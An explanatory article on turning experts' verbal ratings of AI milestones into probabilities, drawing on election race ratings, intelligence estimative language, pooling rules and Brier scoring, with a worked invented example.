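# Turning expert ratings of AI milestones into numerical forecasts: categories, ties and correlated errors

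## Ratings, milestones and ties: the basic ideas

An AI milestone is a stated capability that AI systems will or will not have reached by a stated date, for example that some system passes a particular professional exam without human help by the end of 2028. Experts often judge milestones in words. A rating is an expert's choice of one category from an ordered list, such as likely, leaning yes, toss-up, leaning no and unlikely. Comparing panels, planning around a forecast or checking later who was right requires numbers, and converting ratings into numbers involves several decisions that can change the result.

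The words come from US election forecasting. They are not standard in AI forecasting, where the best-known forecasts are dates and probabilities.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

According to Inside Elections' *Pulling Back the Curtain on Race Ratings*, Kevin Phillips and Alan Baron experimented with rating election races in the late 1970s, but Charlie Cook was the first to make ratings a regular feature, in April 1984. His newsletter, now the Cook Political Report, claims to have pioneered the terms "likely", "lean" and "solid". Wasserman's *There are new rules for election forecasting in the 21st century* (2014) lists its seven categories: Solid, Likely and Lean Democratic, Toss Up, and Lean, Likely and Solid Republican. Sabato's Crystal Ball, a forecasting group at the University of Virginia, uses a similar seven-category scale, while the newsletter Inside Elections adds a "tilt"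 category on each side for a total of nine, as City & State's *What goes into the election ratings* explains.

Each rater words its definitions a little differently. Ballotpedia's *Race rating definitions and methods* summarizes them as the general meanings in the table. The right-hand column adds the closest rating on a five-step scale for milestones.

| Election rating | General definition | Closest milestone rating |
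|---|---|---|
| Safe or Solid | One party has a clear edge and the race is not competitive | none |
| Likely | One party has a clear edge, but an upset is possible | likely, unlikely |
| Lean | One party has a small edge, but the race is competitive | leaning yes, leaning no |
| Tilt | One party has a slight edge and the race is highly competitive | none |
| Toss-up | Neither party has an edge | toss-up |

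These ratings concern who will win, not by how much. Inside Elections never rated the 2018 Senate race in Texas as more competitive than Likely Republican, although its analysts thought the Democrat could come close, and he lost by 3 points. A "likely" rating for a milestone can be read the same way, as a judgement that AI will reach the milestone in time, not about how far it will exceed it.

Most raters choose a label such as Likely by judgement. An Inside Elections editor told City & State that his team has no algorithm that turns inputs into a rating. Some outlets tie their labels to numbers. Fox News' *Power Rankings* convert a model's estimate into a label, and Race to the WH's *Partisan Lean* prints the percentages next to the labels, with Likely at 85–95% and Safe at 95% or more. Ratings made by judgement don't come with a number, so someone has to assign one.

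### Order without distances

Ordered categories show that an expert thinks a "likely" milestone is more probable than a "leaning yes" one, and a "leaning yes" one more probable than a toss-up, but not how much more probable. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal. Numbering the categories 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and doing arithmetic with those numbers assumes that the steps between categories are all the same size.

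The election record shows how wrong that can be. Jasny's *How Accurate Are Cook Political Report's Race Ratings?* compiled the newsletter's final ratings back to 1984. Lean ratings were right about 94% of the time, Likely ratings about 97%, and Solid ratings almost always, while Toss Ups split almost evenly between the parties. Moving from Toss Up to Lean therefore raises a party's chance of winning by roughly 44 percentage points, and moving from Lean to Likely raises it by about 3.

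The distances between categories also differ from one rater to the next. Split Ticket's *What's In A Rating?* (2024) compared final ratings for the general elections of 2016 to 2022 and found that the Crystal Ball, which defines Lean as a small edge, was right in 77% of its Lean races, far below Cook's figure for the same category. The two raters draw the line for Lean in different places, so the gap doesn't mean that either is making a mistake, but readers can't tell from the label alone where each line is.

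An expert who answers "toss-up" about an AI milestone may mean 50%, or may only mean that the case is too close to call comfortably. Wallsten and Budescu (1995) report in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* that most probability phrases cover a range of values even for a single person. When experimenters asked for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could stand for, the typical gap ran from about 0.1 for "almost certain" to over 0.5 for "possible". "Tossup" is one of the few exceptions, because most people read it as one specific value. It is looser as the name of a category. In Cook Political Report's *Historically toss races break decidedly toward one party*, a Toss Up is a race that either party has a reasonable chance of winning, so one party can still be the favourite. Split Ticket infers from the very high accuracy of Cook's Lean ratings that Cook's Toss Ups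 must include races with a favourite.

### Why experts answer in words at all

Asking experts for percentages from the start would avoid the ambiguity of words. People who run panels have decent reasons for not always doing this, though the evidence for those reasons is patchier than is often assumed.

Juanchich and Sirota's *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* reviews that evidence. In one survey, 50 of 66 Norwegian family physicians preferred words to numbers for telling a patient how well a flu vaccine was likely to work. In another study, three of four basketball experts gave nearly all their predictions in words, and the fourth gave nearly all of his in numbers. But experiments usually ask people to choose between a vague phrase and one exact percentage. When other researchers replaced the exact percentage with a range as vague as the phrase, such as 30–40%, most participants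 chose the range. People may therefore prefer words partly because they dislike false precision.

Juanchich and Sirota found a similar pattern in their own experiments. Participants mostly used words for uncertainty that came from their own lack of knowledge and numbers for uncertainty that came from known frequencies, though the difference shrank a great deal when the experimenters held precision constant. Uncertainty about AI milestones comes mostly from lack of knowledge, since there is seldom a series of past cases to count. AI experts may well prefer words too, but that is an inference from other fields. There was little evidence that forecasters choose words to avoid blame, since the basketball experts did not use words more often when the recipients had money at stake on the predictions.

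The most interesting argument for asking experts to forecast in words is that doing so may change what they think about. Zimmer (2013), in *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty*, a paper that dates from the 1980s, asked 24 bank clerks who dealt in foreign exchange to predict the dollar rate against the Deutschmark four weeks ahead. Twelve answered in their own words, as they would to a client, and twelve gave a percentage change. The clerks who used words considered the stability of the German government, for example, as well as economic figures, whereas the others considered only things that people usually express in numbers. The verbal forecasts were also more correct and more consistent. However, the experiment was very small and covered only one exchange rate. Before comparing the groups, Zimmer also translated the verbal forecasts with a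 technique similar to one he had used to measure what each person meant by their words, whereas a single translation table for a whole panel ignores differences in what its members mean.

*Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites several studies in which people who receive forecasts, by contrast, prefer numbers because they are more precise. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that readers interpret phrases like "very likely" in different ways and that official tables of numerical equivalents are often ignored. Speakers also tend to switch to numbers when a misunderstanding could have serious consequences, as in medicine and intelligence analysis, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025).

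Percentages taken directly from experts can also be unreliable. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites studies in which people's intuitive probabilities were overconfident compared with actual hit rates, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* adds that a percentage such as 65% is often only an approximation, because speakers treat multiples of five as round numbers. Still, someone eventually has to choose a value. As Wallsten and Budescu put it, crudely by their own account, "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions".

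### What kind of number, and how to judge it

A point forecast is a single number that serves as the forecast. For AI milestones it takes one of three forms.

- A probability, for one milestone. A forecast of 0.70 that AI reaches it leaves 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 that it does not.
- A count or share, for a set of milestones. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 the expected count is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 milestones out of three, a share of 1.8 / 3 = 60%. The expected count is the average number that AI would reach, so it need not be a whole number.
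- A date, usually the median, by which the chance of arrival has climbed to 50%. If that chance is 0.40 by the end of 2028 and 0.60 by the end of 2030, and rises evenly in between, the median is 2028 + 2 × (0.50 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 2029, meaning the end of that year.

Forecast dates get the most attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a large expert survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. That is equivalent to a probability of 0.50 that the milestone is reached by 2047.

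Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. As Split Ticket notes, an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of these among the field's main weaknesses.

Calibration alone is a low bar. Jasny points out that Cook could rate every remotely competitive race a Toss Up, would then almost never make a wrong call, and would still see those races split about evenly in the long run. Such ratings would be honest and nearly useless. The Brier score catches the difference. It is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over N forecasts:

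Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 if the milestone arrives and (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who always answers 0.80, and sees 80% of those milestones arrive, averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the first forecaster's milestones arrive half the time, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better because their forecasts are further from 0.50.

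### A small example

The following panel is invented. Four experts, A to D, have each rated six milestones, M1 to M6.

| Milestone | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | likely | likely | likely | leaning yes |
| M2 | likely | leaning yes | leaning yes | toss-up |
| M3 | likely | likely | leaning no | leaning no |
| M4 | toss-up | toss-up | toss-up | toss-up |
| M5 | leaning yes | toss-up | toss-up | leaning no |
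| M6 | leaning no | leaning no | unlikely | unlikely |

The working values for the five categories are also invented round numbers, symmetrical about 0.50. How to derive defensible values is a separate problem.

| likely | leaning yes | toss-up | leaning no | unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

### Three things people call a tie

Even in a table this small, "tie" could mean several things, and a forecaster who handles them all alike will get odd results.

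A toss-up is a rating by one expert. D rates M2 a toss-up, but the other three experts are all on the yes side, so the panel is far from a tie.

A split vote is a property of the panel, and it occurs when as many experts are on the yes side as on the no side. M3 is a split vote with no toss-ups, since two experts are on each side. M5 has one expert on each side and two toss-ups. M4 also meets the definition, with zero experts on each side, but its four undecided experts are in a different situation from M3's two confident pairs, who contradict each other.

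A tie can also occur when the pooled probability is exactly 50%, the threshold. This kind of tie arises only after someone converts the ratings to numbers and combines them, and it need not coincide with a split vote. If two experts give 0.90 and 0.40, the vote is split but the average is 0.65. With three experts at 0.70, 0.40 and 0.40, the vote is two to one for no, yet the average is exactly 0.50. Such ties would be rare if experts could give any percentage, but they are common on a five-step scale with symmetrical values, because a "leaning yes" and a "leaning no" average exactly 50%.

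### Four steps from ratings to forecast

1. Mapping. The forecaster replaces each rating with a probability from a fixed table, such as the working values above.
2. Pooling. The forecaster combines the experts' judgements of one milestone into one judgement. Averaging the probabilities is one way. Majority rule, which calls the milestone yes or no by the side that more experts take, is another.
3. Tie rule. The forecaster decides how toss-ups and split votes enter the forecast. A toss-up might count as 0.50, or as half a vote, or drop out.
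4. Total. The forecaster adds the milestones' probabilities to get an expected count, or counts the milestones called yes.

Some of these steps can be skipped or reordered. Majority rule requires no mapping, only knowing which side each category is on. A forecaster who drops toss-ups applies the tie rule before pooling. If the goal is a probability for each milestone, a pooled value of 0.50 can stand, but a yes-or-no forecast requires a decision. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) faced such choices when it had computer scientists rate AI on test questions, and it computed the results under several rules.

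Ten milestones with a probability of 0.50 each have an expected count of 10 × 0.50 = 5, but that is an average over many possible outcomes. In US elections, the closest races tend to break disproportionately toward one party, as the Cook Political Report found in a review of twelve election cycles. If AI milestones behave at all similarly, it would not be very surprising if eight of the ten were met, or only two.

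## From a category to a probability

On a real panel, a forecaster has to defend the probability assigned to each category. That probability could represent either what the expert meant by the word or how often events happen when experts describe them with it. If an expert uses "likely" to mean 85%, but only 60% of the milestones they call "likely" arrive, a mapping based on meaning gives 0.85 and a mapping based on results gives 0.60.

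### What people mean by probability words

In March 1951, a board that included Sherman Kent, a senior US intelligence officer, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". As Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a State Department official then asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

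Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem with a chart. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that their evidence couldn't justify such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
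| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent treated "likely" as a synonym of "probable" and "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not". He was slightly inconsistent, because a note to the chart equates "unlikely" with about one chance in four, not the 30% given for "probably not". The chart never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, others objected that it gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

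Around the same time, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* examined whether intelligence professionals shared such meanings without being told them. The 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers who responded matched 41 expressions to percentages in steps of ten. Wark counted an expression as agreed if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 percentage points of the most common answer. The table gives some of the analysts' results.

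| Expression | Most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Better than even chance | 60% | 78% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |

This is better agreement than Kent's story suggests, at least for the plainer words. It is still fairly loose, because "within 10 points" allows a band 20 points wide, and about one analyst in six fell outside it for "likely". The policy officers, who read intelligence reports rather than write them, consistently chose lower numbers than the analysts. Wark also suspected that people who disliked numerical definitions had not bothered to reply.

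In Wark's results, "likely" corresponds to 70% and "unlikely" to 20%, which add up to 90%. A symmetrical mapping, such as 0.85 and 0.15, assumes that the two values add up to 100%. If an expert rates one milestone likely and another unlikely, the expected number of milestones reached is 1.00 under that mapping and 0.90 under Wark's figures.

Wark's 70% for "likely" comes from respondents who saw the word in a list that also had "highly likely" and "almost certainly". On the five-step milestone scale "likely" is the top category, so an expert who is 97% sure has to use it too. Wark's figure therefore doesn't show that 0.85 is too high for "likely" on the milestone scale.

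*Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) describes a way to measure what a probability phrase such as "likely" means to one person. The participant sees two wheels of chance, each divided into sectors, and judges which wheel fits the phrase better and by how much. The experimenters use many such judgements to build a membership function, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the phrase does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). Most of these functions have a single peak.

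A membership function can give more than one number for the same word. Suppose that for one expert "likely" fits 0.60 to degree 0.5, 0.70 to degree 1.0, 0.80 to degree 0.8 and 0.90 to degree 0.7. The best-fitting probability is 0.70. The average, weighted by how well each probability fits, is higher:

(0.60 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 1.0 + 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.7) / (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 2.27 / 3.0 ≈ 0.76

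Budescu and Wallsten consider both reasonable candidates for the single best value and leave the choice to experiments. Measuring a membership function for every expert and every category would be a lot of work for a panel on AI milestones. I know of no strong case for doing it, since a difference of six points is small compared with the disagreements between experts.

A fixed list of categories removes some of the variety in how people express probabilities. In one experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, 20 people who could choose their own words used 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. But people can still disagree widely about what an official phrase means. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than 5,000 people gave percentages for common phrases in an online quiz, and that their answers varied most for "realistic possibility".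 British intelligence defines that phrase as a 40–50% chance.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

In Wark's survey, the most common answer for "possibly" was 50%, but answers ranged from about 10% to 80%. Some respondents may have thought "possibly" means an even chance, but 50% is also a natural answer for someone who can't narrow the range.

When a respondent marked several neighbouring percentages, Wark recorded their mean. As he points out, Kent's range for "possible", 10% to 90%, would therefore have been recorded as 50%. This would have erased Kent's distinction between "possible", which he wanted analysts to reserve for events whose odds they could not estimate, and "chances about even", which he wanted them to use when they had estimated the odds at close to 50%.

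On a five-step scale for milestones, an expert who has studied a milestone closely and concluded that the chances are even has to choose "toss-up", and so does an expert who has never thought about it. If the milestones rated "toss-up" for lack of an opinion arrive only 20% of the time, a forecast of 0.50 for them is 30 percentage points too high. A separate "no opinion" option would distinguish the two cases and add almost no work for the panel. The probability assigned to a genuine toss-up would then depend on the tie rule.

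### Ranges printed beside the words

The most direct way to turn a category into a probability is to print a range next to each category and use the midpoint. Several official bodies have published such ranges, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three of them side by side. The midpoints in the last column are calculated from those ranges.

| Body | Range for "likely" | Midpoint |
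|---|---|---|
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | 66–90% | 0.78 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 66–100% | 0.83 |
| NATO | 60–90% | 0.75 |

The IPCC's range for "likely" includes its whole range for "very likely", 90–100%. Taking the midpoint of the "likely" range makes little sense, because an author who believed something was 95% probable would normally choose the stronger phrase.

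People interpret a probability phrase more accurately when its numerical range appears right beside it. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 participants statements containing probability phrases from a US intelligence standard and compared several ways of supplying the official ranges. When the range stood in brackets right after the phrase, participants' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time, against 32% when they saw no ranges. A separate table helps much less. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which giving people the IPCC's conversion table only slightly improved the match. People in those studies also read high-probability phrases as too low and low-probability ones as too high. Medical research fits this pattern. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review,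 gives an average of 84% for "very likely", below the 90% at which the IPCC's range begins. These experiments tested readers, but experts who fill in a rating form also have to interpret its categories, so the ranges belong in the answer options themselves.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the source of the median date of 2047. They asked for probabilities and years directly for milestones, but offered words with percentage ranges for some other questions. One of these was whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

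| Answer | Range | Share of respondents | Midpoint | Share × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.1000 |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% | 0.25 | 0.0875 |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 26% | 0.05 | 0.0130 |

The article prints "20%" where the range for "even odds" should be, apparently by mistake, so the range used here comes from a neighbouring question in the survey. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, so the average probability is the sum of the last column divided by that total, 0.3605 / 1.01 ≈ 0.36.

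That figure depends on the assumption that the beliefs in each range average out at its middle, which can't be confirmed from the answers. If every respondent's belief were at the bottom of the chosen range, the average would be about 0.25, and if every belief were at the top, it would be about 0.47. Both extremes are implausible, but beliefs could plausibly sit somewhat above or below the middle. If those who answered "unlikely" had an average belief of 0.20 instead of 0.25, the overall average would fall by nearly two percentage points. Wide ranges leave the most room for such errors, and 10–40% and 60–90% each span 30 points.

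The same word can also have different ranges within one survey. Grace and colleagues asked how likely respondents found an argument that AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In that question, "about even chance" covered 41–60%. The neighbouring ranges were also 20 points wide, so "likely" meant 61–80%, with a midpoint of about 0.70, compared with 0.75 in the question on AI's reasons. (The article's chart shows the ranges in reverse order, with "quite likely" at 0–20%, which again looks like a misprint.) Anyone who reuses survey answers needs the ranges from the specific question.

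### Past hit rates

Printed ranges show what experts believe, but experts can be wrong in a consistent direction. If enough of their past ratings have known outcomes, a forecaster can instead set each category's probability to the share of its past events that happened. Election ratings have by far the longest record of known outcomes.

| Ratings | Lean calls right | Likely calls right |
|---|---|---|
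| Cook Political Report, final ratings since 1984 | 94% | 97% |
| Cook Political Report, House ratings from July and August | 85.7% | 94.9% |
| FiveThirtyEight, final ratings 2016–2022 | 78% | 92% |

The first row is from Jasny, the second from Political Arithmetic's *Race Ratings as Probability Estimates* (2020), which quotes an academic study of Cook's ratings, and the third from Split Ticket.

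The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight is a useful test because its ratings came from statistical models and it defined "lean" as a probability of 60–75%. The midpoint of that range is 67.5%, but 78% of the "lean" ratings came true. So even where a category had an exact numerical definition, the midpoint and the hit rate gave different probabilities. Luck may explain part of the gap, because the number of races was limited.

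The choice between these rows changes some experts' totals but not others'. In the small example, expert A rated three milestones likely, one leaning yes, one toss-up and one leaning no. With the working values, A's expected count is 3 × 0.85 + 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.35 = 4.05 out of six. With Cook's final hit rates, and their mirror images on the no side, it is 3 × 0.97 + 0.94 + 0.50 + 0.06 = 4.41. Expert C rated one milestone likely, one leaning yes, two toss-ups, one leaning no and one unlikely. The yes and no ratings cancel out, so C's expected count is 3.00 under any symmetrical mapping that puts toss-ups at 0.50.

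Hit rates need a lot of data. Suppose that a panel has rated ten past milestones likely and nine of them have arrived. The raw hit rate is 0.90, but ten cases can't pin it down. A standard correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every hit rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the results come in. After h hits in n cases the estimate is then

(h + 1) / (n + 2) = (9 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 0.83

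and there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 0.64 and 0.97. That interval covers almost every value that anyone would seriously propose for "likely". With 90 hits in 100 the estimate would be 0.89 and the interval about 0.84 to 0.94. The formula also prevents a perfect record from producing certainty, since ten hits in ten give 11 / 12 ≈ 0.92.

Political Arithmetic gives a real example of the problem. Across the presidential elections of 2012 and 2016, Inside Elections' October ratings put eight states in Lean and seven in Likely. The favoured party won seven of the Lean states and six of the Likely ones. The raw rates are 88% for Lean and 86% for Likely, so a mapping based on those two elections alone would wrongly give Lean the higher probability. Political Arithmetic correctly found that the results were consistent with true rates of 85% for Lean and 95% for Likely, but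 samples this small are also consistent with many other rates. The calculation also treats the states as independent, although forecasts for states in the same election often miss in the same direction.

Forecasters can combine a category's printed range with a short track record by treating the range's midpoint as a summary of earlier cases and adding the new results. If a forecaster gives a midpoint of 0.75 the weight of 20 earlier milestones, 15 of them hits, then nine hits in ten new cases move the value to (15 + 9) / (20 + 10) = 0.80. The weight of 20 is a judgement, which this method makes explicit.

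### Why election hit rates do not carry over to AI milestones

There are several reasons not to apply Cook's 94% and 97% to AI, and the most obvious is the time between forecast and outcome. Cook usually published its final ratings in late October or early November, shortly before the vote, while AI milestones are often years away. In the Lean category, Cook's House ratings from July and August were right 85.7% of the time, compared with 94% for the final ratings, although the 94% also includes other offices. The few extra months may account for much of that difference.

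A category's hit rate also depends on which cases the rater keeps out of it. Cook, for example, leaves some favourites among its Toss Ups. Jasny also describes an old policy under which Cook generally rated incumbents no worse than Toss Up unless they were under indictment, which kept some probable losers in that category. An AI expert who calls a milestone "leaning yes" follows none of these conventions.

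There is a less visible problem with base rates. In an election one side has to win on a known day, and for any given party the overall chance is often not far from even. A milestone has no such balance, because it can simply fail to arrive by its date. Suppose that an expert rates 60% of the milestones that will arrive as likely, and 10% of those that won't. If half of all milestones on the list arrive, the hit rate of "likely" is

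(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

If only a fifth of them arrive, it is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.60

A list of ambitious milestones with near deadlines can have a much lower hit rate than a list of easy ones, even when the same experts use the same words and are equally good at telling milestones that will be met from those that won't. This limits how far a panel's record on one set of AI milestones applies to the next.

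### A threshold model

A more formal approach supposes that each expert has a belief on a continuous scale and that the rating form cuts this scale into categories. Let θ be a milestone's position on the hidden scale, s the spread of experts' beliefs around it, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on the cut-offs between categories, counted from the bottom. If beliefs follow a normal curve, the share of experts who choose category k is

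P(k) = Φ((τₖ − θ) / s) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − θ) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. The lowest category has no lower cut-off and the highest has no upper one.

The cut-offs come from how often experts use each category. The panel in the small example gave 24 ratings: 2 unlikely, 5 leaning no, 7 toss-up, 4 leaning yes and 6 likely. For the ratings as a whole, a forecaster can set θ to 0 and s to 1. Two of the 24 ratings, or 8.3%, are below the first cut-off, so that cut-off is −1.38. The others, calculated the same way, are −0.55, 0.21 and 0.67. "Leaning no" is about 0.83 units wide and "leaning yes" only 0.46, so the steps are unequal, as the election record also suggests. These widths are mostly noise with only four experts and six milestones, and they depend on the assumption of a normal curve. The method would work the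 same way on a panel of hundreds. A fuller version gives each expert separate cut-offs, so that a cautious expert's "leaning yes" can represent the same belief as a bolder colleague's "likely".

The model puts ratings on a scale with distances, but the units of that scale are not probabilities, so converting them requires information from outside the ratings. In elections, the hidden scale can be a candidate's lead, and past polls provide that information by showing how far such leads tend to be wrong.

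The Postrider, a website with its own forecasting model, made this connection during the 2024 presidential campaign after its categories had produced an odd result. Its model gave the favourite a 60% chance in every lean state and 85% in every likely state. Any lead between 5 and 10 points counted as likely, so leads of 5.1 and 9.9 points both became 85%. When its writers set all six key swing states to lean Trump, the model still rated the race Lean Trump overall, but it projected 271 electoral votes for Kamala Harris, enough to win. She had many safe states, while many of Trump's large states were only likely or lean, and the model gave her a fraction of each one's votes. Texas and Florida alone gave her about ten.

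The Postrider replaced the steps with a normal curve:

probability of winning = Φ(lead / 6.45)

A lead of 5.5 points now gives Φ(0.85) ≈ 80%, and a lead of 9 points gives Φ(1.40) ≈ 92%. The site kept the labels but changed their boundaries, so "lean" runs from 60% to 85% and "likely" from 85% to 98%, and it prints the probability next to the label. Both probabilities use a spread of 6.45 points, which is poorly justified because the site got it by dividing the mean polling error by the standard deviation of those errors, and that ratio is not a spread in points. If the mean of 4.789 points is an average absolute error and the errors are normal around zero, the usual formula gives a spread of about 6.0. The two probabilities would then be 82% and 93%, so the mistake makes little practical difference.

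AI milestones have no equivalent of a polling lead. A panel could link its categories to probabilities by asking its experts for a percentage as well as a category on a few milestones, then using those answers to place the cut-offs. That would show what the experts mean by their categories, but the panel would still need outcomes to check whether milestones arrive at those rates.

### What rounding into categories costs

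Turning a belief into a category and back into a number loses information, and the Brier score gives a way to measure the loss. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast. The second is the error added by using q instead of p. If The Postrider's newer probabilities are right, the old 85% added an error of (0.80 − 0.85)² = 0.0025 for a lead of 5.5 points and (0.92 − 0.85)² = 0.0049 for a lead of 9 points.

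Those losses are small, but they add up in an expected count. If 20 milestones each have a probability of 0.92 and the mapping assigns them 0.85, the forecast total is 17.0 instead of 18.4. Errors within a category cancel only when beliefs lie on both sides of the category's value.

The next table extends the calculation to a whole scale. It assumes a perfectly calibrated expert whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Replacing each belief in a category of width w with the category's midpoint increases the expected squared error by an average of w² / 12.

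| How the forecaster records the belief | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.167 |
| Five categories from the AI survey, at their midpoints | 0.172 |
| Yes or no, as 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Yes or no, as 1 or 0 | 0.250 |

Using five categories worsens this expert's score by about 3%, and nearly all of that loss comes from the two wide ranges, 10–40% and 60–90%. Reducing every belief to a certain yes or a certain no worsens the score far more, to 0.250. This perfectly calibrated expert then scores the same as a forecaster who answers 0.50 every time.

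Real experts would probably lose less accuracy from using five categories than the table implies, because their percentages are already imprecise. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the answers were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five. If the difference between 70% and 75% is mostly habit, merging them loses little accuracy. That depends on the expert, and a panel can check only by collecting percentages and scoring them before and after rounding.

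The Brier score also barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. If the true chance of a milestone is 0.5% and the lowest category has a value of 5%, the error adds only 0.045² ≈ 0.002 to the expected score, although the forecast is ten times too high. For a milestone such as a dangerous capability, a tenfold error could change what a government or company does, so a panel that rates such milestones needs more categories near the ends of the scale.

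## Combining the ratings of several experts

When experts disagree about a milestone, the best response is arguably for them to compare their reasons and move towards a shared view. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* makes this point but adds that sharing models is hard and takes time. A forecaster who has only the completed rating forms needs a rule for pooling the ratings instead.

### Four pooling rules

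The most common rule averages the mapped probabilities. Statisticians call the result a linear pool, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes it as the prevalent way to combine forecasts. M1 in the small example has three likely ratings and one leaning yes, so its average is (3 × 0.85 + 0.65) / 4 = 0.80. The average reflects the strength of each expert's view, so it would have fallen to 0.675 if D had rated M1 unlikely.

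Averaging hides disagreement among the experts. Two experts rate M3 "likely" (0.85) and two rate it "leaning no" (0.35), so its average is 0.60, the same as for a milestone that all four experts put at 0.60. Publishing the lowest and highest values next to the average would show some of the disagreement.

Averaging also gives the same expected count whether the forecaster pools the experts' probabilities first or adds up each expert's probabilities first. The experts' expected counts are 4.05 for A, 3.70 for B, 3.00 for C and 2.50 for D. Their mean is 3.31, which is also the sum of the six pooled probabilities.

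Averaging log-odds gives more influence to experts who are nearly certain. The odds of a milestone are p / (1 − p), so 0.85 means odds of about 5.7 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, 1.73. The forecaster averages the experts' log-odds to get L and then converts L back into a probability:

pooled probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

For M3, L = (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.62 − 0.62) / 4 ≈ 0.56, which gives a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.60. No other milestone in the example changes by as much, because the working values only range from 0.15 to 0.85. Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities give more different results when some values are closer to 0 or 1. For example, two experts at 0.99 and 0.50 have an average probability of about 0.75, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.91. An expert at exactly 1 would have infinite log-odds and determine the result regardless of the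 other ratings, so this rule can't handle a category with a value of 0 or 1.

Like the plain average, this rule takes into account how strong each expert's view is, but the combined forecast doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. It makes most sense when the experts state their own percentages, since someone who writes 99% rather than 90% has presumably thought about the difference. When they give ratings instead, the forecaster chooses the percentage for the top category, so any extra influence a top rating has comes from that choice and not from the expert.

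Finding the median category requires no mapping. The forecaster orders the ratings from lowest to highest and takes the middle one. This uses the order of the categories but ignores how far the other ratings are from the middle. For example, the median of likely, likely, leaning yes, unlikely and unlikely is leaning yes, and so is the median of two likely ratings and three leaning yes ratings. A panel with an even number of experts may have no single middle rating. The two middle ratings for M3 are likely and leaning no, so the forecaster has to pick one or average their mapped values.

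The median's resistance to extreme answers matters most when the answers have no upper limit. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018, which received 164 complete responses. One question asked when a single broadly capable system would be able to do 99% of the tasks humans are paid to do. Respondents said how many years they thought it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The table shows the 50% answers pooled in three ways.

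| Pooling method | Years until a 50% probability |
|---|---|
| Median of the answers | 50 |
| Mean of the answers | 106 |
| Median aggregation of curves fitted to each person's answers | 56 |

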